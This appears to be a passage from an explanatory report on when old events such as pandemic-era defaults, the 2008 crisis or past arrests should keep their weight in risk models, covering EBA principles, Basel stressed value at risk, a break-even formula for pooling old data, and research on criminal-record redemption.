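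The clinical evidence supports trying recalibration, the simpler correction, first. Seven studies in the review recalibrated a model, and all found that recalibration restored accurate levels of risk. It often did not improve the ranking, as expected from the arithmetic. Five studies found that a full refit also improved calibration, but often by no more than recalibration did. Most of these models still ranked patients well, so a refit had little to improve.

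One procedure in the review automatically chooses among the old model, recalibrated versions of it and a full refit on new data. It selects the simplest one whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of the more complex ones. It tended to recommend larger changes when calibration had deteriorated more and when more new data were available. If the lender has little new data, it should repeat the comparison as outcomes arrive.

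A refit can include older data. In one simulation that Guo and colleagues describe, a model's false alarms affected the outcomes that staff later recorded. Refitting on all available data protected better against the resulting bias than refitting on recent data alone, because the model had influenced fewer of the older records.

### A policy for banks after the pandemic

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps set common standards for bank supervision in the European Union, had to deal with pandemic data that made borrowers look safer. Governments let borrowers postpone payments, guaranteed loans and paid part of workers' wages. Defaults fell in 2020 and 2021, although many businesses were in trouble. A bank that relied on data from those years would underestimate risk once the support ended.

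Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. In June 2022, after banks and supervisors had asked how to use the pandemic data, the European Banking Authority (EBA) published four principles for such models, *Principles that should be applied in ensuring representativeness of the IRB-relevant data*. The EBA (2022) said the principles could also guide other models, such as those for accounting.

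The first principle is to keep following the existing guidelines, which distinguish ranking borrowers from estimating how often each group defaults. For the ranking, a bank can choose a sample that represents its current borrowers and leave out unsuitable data. For the default rates, it should keep all the data, adjust the estimate, and add a margin for the extra uncertainty. A bank could therefore leave out 2020 when it estimates how much weight to give a borrower's income, but it still has to account for 2020 in the long-run default rate.

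The second principle applies when a model's average risk estimate has fallen significantly since the end of 2019 without recalibration. For example, wage support might have made borrowers' incomes look unusually healthy. The bank should check whether the model's original data contained similar values and whether the link between income and default still holds. If not, it should rebuild the model on a suitable sample where necessary. Meanwhile, it can treat the unusual values as missing or as outliers.

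A lower estimate needs no correction if the bank can show that borrowers really have become safer. To show this, the bank has to find the same link between the improved inputs and default with and without the pandemic data, which it can test with an event-deletion refit.

Under the third principle, banks should wait before they lower a long-run default rate. Suppose a bank had eight years with a default rate of 2%, followed by two years at 1%. Its ten-year average is 1.8%, but it would keep using 2% until it was sufficiently sure that the fall would last. If the support had only delayed some failures and the next two years were at 3%, the twelve-year average would be 2% again.

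The fourth principle is similar but concerns the estimate of how much a bank loses on each default in a recession. A bank should not lower that estimate until the pandemic's effect has appeared in actual losses. If there are signs that losses will rise, it should add a margin straight away.

Governments had used some support measures in earlier crises, and the EBA says a bank shouldn't automatically regard data affected by those measures as unrepresentative. Temporary measures that were new in the pandemic are a warning sign that the data may be unrepresentative, and the bank has to assess how many of its borrowers they affected.

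The policy is deliberately one-sided because a bank with too little capital can fail and harm its depositors and other banks. But if the default rate had stayed at 1%, the bank in the example would have held more capital than it needed for as long as it kept using 2%.

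## When should an old event keep its weight?

The European Banking Authority's caution about lowering default rates protects depositors but doesn't necessarily give the most accurate estimate. Accuracy depends on how much conditions have changed since the old records were made and how many recent records the bank has.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a lender wants to estimate its current average loss per loan from n recent observations and m old ones. The observations are all independent and have the same noise variance v, but the old average differs from the current one by d.

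An estimate from the recent observations alone has a mean squared error of v/n. Pooling all the observations cuts the noise to v/(n + m). But the old ones make up m/(n + m) of the pool, so they shift the estimate by d times that share. The mean squared error of the pooled estimate is the noise plus the square of the shift:

v/(n + m) + d²m²/(n + m)²

Pooling helps only if this is smaller than v/n. Subtracting v/(n + m) from both sides leaves d²m²/(n + m)² < vm/(n(n + m)), which simplifies to

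d² < v(1/n + 1/m).

With 25 recent observations, 100 old ones and a variance of 1, the right-hand side is 0.05. The old data therefore help only if the average has shifted by less than about 0.22, under a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. A larger archive lowers this limit, to 0.20 with a million old observations, because the recent ones then have almost no influence on the pooled average.

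The lender can also take a weighted mix of the two averages. The error is smallest when the old average's share of the mix is

(v/n) / (v/n + v/m + d²).

| Shift d | Error, recent data only | Error, all data pooled | Error, best mix | Old average's share of the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 80% |
| 0.22 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.168 | 0.035 | 13% |
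| 1 | 0.040 | 0.648 | 0.038 | 4% |

At the break-even point, pooling old data and discarding it give the same error, but the best mix of the two has a 40% smaller error. Giving old data partial weight is therefore often better than keeping it at full weight or deleting it.

All this assumes that the lender knows d. In practice, the lender must estimate d from the difference between the two averages, which has a standard error of √(v/n + v/m), also 0.22. The break-even shift always equals this standard error, so the data can't reliably show whether the true shift is above or below it. A significance test at the 5% level would detect a shift of 0.22 only 17% of the time. It would miss a shift twice that size about half the time, although pooling would then more than triple the error, from 0.040 to 0.136. If the lender instead discarded the old data whenever the estimated shift exceeded 0.22,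 it would throw away good data 32% of the time when nothing had changed.

Waiting for more recent data doesn't resolve this, because the limit shrinks along with the standard error. With 400 recent observations, the limit is 0.11. By then the lender hardly needs the archive. Even if the old data still fitted perfectly, adding it would reduce the error only from 0.0025 to 0.002.

Information from outside the two samples can help more. If averages in other regions typically shifted by about 0.5 after similar events, the lender can use that figure in the formula and give the old average a share of 13%. The lender may also know that the refinery has reopened, which is better evidence of a change than 25 noisy observations.

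### Keeping a crisis in the calculation

The break-even rule works poorly for rare disasters because it concerns averages and weighs overestimates and underestimates equally. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, 82% of decades will have none, so an estimate based only on the last ten years will usually be zero. Ten years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, since at the 5% significance level they rule out only yearly chances above 26%.

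In 2007, banks could base their value at risk on a single recent year, and that year had been calm. During the crisis, most banks lost much more on trading than the minimum capital the rules had required. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011) required banks to add a second figure, *stressed value at risk*, by the end of 2011.

To calculate it, a bank applies the price movements from a continuous 12-month period of severe financial stress to its current portfolio. The Committee suggests 2007/2008 as suitable for many portfolios, and the bank's supervisor has to approve the choice of period. If shares fell by 9% over some ten-day stretch of the stress year, €100 million of shares today would lose €9 million in the calculation. The stress year stays in use however old it gets, so the stressed figure has no ghost effect.

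The capital requirement is roughly three times the average ordinary value at risk over the last 60 days plus three times the average stressed value at risk, and supervisors can raise both multipliers. Suppose a bank has an ordinary value at risk of €1 million and a stressed one of €4 million. It needs €3 million of capital for the first and €12 million for the second, or €15 million in all. If a crisis as bad as the stress year lifts the ordinary figure to €4 million, the total rises by 60%, to €24 million. Under the old rule, the requirement would have quadrupled from €3 million to €12 million, just when capital was hardest to raise.

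The stressed figure doesn't forecast the next ten days. Supervisors compare the ordinary figure with a bank's actual losses and raise the multiplier if it performs badly, but they don't test the stressed figure this way. An event can therefore have almost no weight in a forecast and full weight in a separate calculation of what would happen if it happened again. Similarly, the lender could use the closure's slope of 2 only to estimate what today's loans would lose if the refinery shut again.

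The replacement rule, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, uses *expected shortfall* instead of the sum of two figures. Expected shortfall here is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The bank searches a record going back at least to 2007 for the 12 months in which its current portfolio would have lost the most. Every day in those 12 months has equal weight, and the bank must repeat the search at least every quarter.

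Many prices don't have histories that long, so the bank does the search with a smaller set that does, then scales up the result:

stressed shortfall × (current shortfall with all prices / current shortfall with the smaller set)

The ratio can't be less than 1. If the stressed shortfall is €8 million and the two current shortfalls are €3 million and €2.4 million, the result is €8 million × 3/2.4, or €10 million. Recent data affect only the ratio, which stays the same if a calm year halves both current shortfalls. For a fixed portfolio, a new crisis can raise the stressed shortfall, but quiet years can't lower it.

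*Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (2018) tested a similar rule on two portfolios, basing the capital requirement on the worst 12 months of the previous ten years. When expected shortfall was calculated from only the latest 250 days, both portfolios had far too little capital just before the 2007 crisis, and the requirement then rose sharply. Under the worst-12-months rule, the requirement rose only moderately. In early 2007, the ten-year search included the Russian crisis of 1998 and the collapse in technology shares from 2000. For these portfolios, those episodes were apparently a fair guide to what came next. However, the test covers only one crisis, the one that prompted the rule.

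A past crisis can also make some portfolios look too safe. In its 2013 consultation on the new rules, the Basel Committee warned that correlations from stress periods are not always prudent. A bank might own one company's shares and bet against those of a similar company. In a crash both fall together, so the bet cancels most of the loss, but in ordinary times the two prices can drift apart. The Committee therefore took correlations from a long period for the simpler formula it offers as an alternative to banks' own models. Searching for each portfolio's own worst year helps, but it can't find a kind of crisis that isn't in the record. A bank could arrange its positions to do well in a repeat of 2008 and still be exposed to a different kind of crisis.

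Banks might also pick a convenient stress year. In 2013, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published an exercise in which 17 banks modelled the same hypothetical portfolios. The capital requirement for the broadest portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. The choice of stress period explained little of the variation for most portfolios, though it mattered for some complex credit positions. The number of years of data a bank used mattered more.

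Governments have been slow to adopt the replacement. According to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026), the EU had postponed it several times, most recently to January 2027, and the European Commission planned to offset its effect on capital for three years. Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) reports that the UK would let banks keep their existing models until the start of 2028. In the United States, the replacement was still a proposal in March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026).

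### How long does an arrest predict another?

Researchers have measured how long the extra risk lasts after some old events. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used the records of more than 88,000 people first arrested as adults in New York State in 1980. They had 27 years of later records and focused on people who were 16, 18 or 20 at that first arrest.

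For each later year, they took the people with no new arrest so far and calculated the share whom police arrested that year. They compared this share, called the *hazard*, with the arrest rate among all New Yorkers of the same age in the same year. The table shows how many years the hazard took to fall to that rate.

| First arrest | Age 16 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
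| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The hazard declines partly because each year without an arrest is new evidence about the person, so it can fall even if nobody changes. Suppose half of a group has a 30% chance of arrest each year and the other half has a 2% chance. The hazard starts at 16%. After five years, most of the high-risk half have been arrested, and the hazard among those still arrest-free is 6.4%. After ten years it is 2.9%. An "ever arrested" flag would miss this, and so would a model that discounted arrests only by how long ago they happened. Such a model would treat ten years at liberty the same as ten years in prison, where a person has little chance to be arrested.

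The table probably understates how long the hazard takes to fall to the general population's chance of arrest. The general rate is the number of arrests divided by the population, so someone arrested three times in a year counts three times, while the hazard counts each person only once. If ten arrests per hundred people involved only six people, the chance of arrest would be 6%, not 10%, and the hazard would take longer to fall that far. The data also leave out arrests in other states, and Blumstein and Nakamura note that including them would lengthen the times. People whose only arrests had been sealed are missing from the file too, but they may have been at lower risk, so including them could shorten the times.

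The benchmark came from an unusual period. Violent crime rose sharply in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when these people were in their twenties, and the general arrest rate at the crossing points was between 8.6% and 10.5% a year. If arrests later halved for everyone, with or without a record, the crossing times might not change much. But if arrests fell more for people without a record, an employer who still used the old times would clear people too early.

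People who have never been arrested are a more demanding comparison. Their estimated risk was below 3% a year even at age 16. The risk for people first arrested at 18 came close to theirs but was still higher after 20 years. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore asked how long it would take to come within a margin that an employer might accept. With a margin of five percentage points, and allowing for sampling error, it took 4.8 years after a property offence and 8.0 years after a violent one. That margin is generous, because when the never-arrested have a risk below 3%, a person within the margin can have more than two and a half times their risk.

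CDIA (2021), a paper hosted by the Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group, uses this difference to object to the idea of redemption. It argues that people with an earlier arrest always have a statistically significantly higher risk of arrest than people without one. This is compatible with the table because the table compares people who have an earlier arrest to everyone of the same age, including people with recent arrests. A statistically significant difference can also be small, and the size of the gap after a given number of years is more useful to an employer than whether it has reached exactly zero.

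*Redeemed Compared to Whom?* questions the use of age in the benchmark. It describes two job applicants who were each convicted once, one at 20 and the other at 30, and who have both gone ten years without an arrest. Under the approach of Blumstein and Nakamura and three other studies, the first applicant's risk of arrest has to match that of other 30-year-olds, and the second's has to match that of other 40-year-olds. Since risk falls with age, the older applicant faces a stricter standard and could fail it despite being less likely to be arrested than a 30-year-old with no record. Blumstein and Nakamura mention the same possibility and suggest that an employer could set one acceptable level of risk for everyone.

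Studies agree reasonably well that the risk falls steeply in the first years. An earlier study by Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway of people born in Philadelphia also found that the risk for people with a record moved towards the risk for those without. The exact number of years is much less certain. Blumstein and Nakamura call their findings preliminary in the National Institute of Justice's *Redemption in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, and they planned to repeat the analysis in other states and with people first arrested in 1985, 1990 and 1995.

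### Fixed limits in law

Laws usually set one period for many different cases. According to Blumstein and Nakamura, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act bars companies that sell criminal records from reporting arrests more than seven years old. Port workers who need a federal security pass also face a seven-year limit on convictions for certain crimes. Blumstein and Nakamura know of no empirical basis for that figure and suggest that five years may have seemed too short and ten too long.

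A seven-year limit is longer than seven of the nine times in the table, but shorter than the times for robbery at 16 and 18. A limit that varied with the offence and the person's age would fit the data better. It would also be harder for people to understand and for officials to apply, and its extra precision would depend on estimates from one state and one year.

Under the UK's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, people with certain convictions don't have to reveal them to an employer once a set period has passed, and the law treats them as if they had never committed the crime. In the United States, courts can seal or expunge a record, but police and courts can almost always still see it, and private databases may keep their own copies. A record may therefore remain in the data a model learns from after it has legally expired.

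### Whether it predicts and whether to use it

A record can still be predictive after it has become unfair to use. The National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment* (2011) explains the researchers' view that an employer should stop considering a record once the person is no riskier than others of the same age. At that point the person is still riskier, on average, than an applicant with no record, so an employer who cared only about risk would prefer the other applicant. Data can show when that point arrives, but whether the employer should ignore the remaining difference is a judgement about how much extra risk employers ought to accept so that people can start again.

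There are practical reasons to give old arrests less weight in hiring. Steady work is one of the strongest predictors that a person will stop offending, so employers who turn people away because of old arrests may help to keep the risk high. When an employer keeps using a burglary from someone's teens, the applicant also bears the harm by losing the job, whereas a bank that keeps 2008 in its calculations for too long bears it itself by holding more capital than it needs.

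But hiding a record also affects people who never had one. Suppose 10% of applicants have an old record and a 6% risk, and the rest have a 2% risk. An employer who can't see the records has to assume 2.4% for everyone. If 30% of the applicants in one visible group have a record, an employer willing to judge by group would assume 3.2% for all of its members, including the 70% whose risk is 2%. Blumstein and Nakamura cite research on this kind of *statistical discrimination*, in which employers who can't check records rely on characteristics such as race.

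The same thing can happen in a model without anyone intending it. If a lender deletes old defaults from its data, model fitting can shift their weight to correlated features, such as the borrower's neighbourhood. To check for this, the lender can compare predictions from before and after the deletion for people who never defaulted, as in an event-deletion refit. If their predicted risk has risen, the deletion has shifted some of the defaulters' risk onto them.

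A few US states instead issue certificates of rehabilitation, which remove some legal restrictions and confirm that a person has stayed out of trouble. The employer still sees the old arrest, but also sees evidence of the person's conduct since then. This avoids the problem with hidden records, though the employer can still reject the applicant. Blumstein and Nakamura also suggest that a law could protect employers from negligent hiring lawsuits when an applicant's last arrest was long enough ago, which would remove one reason for rejecting people whose risk is already low.
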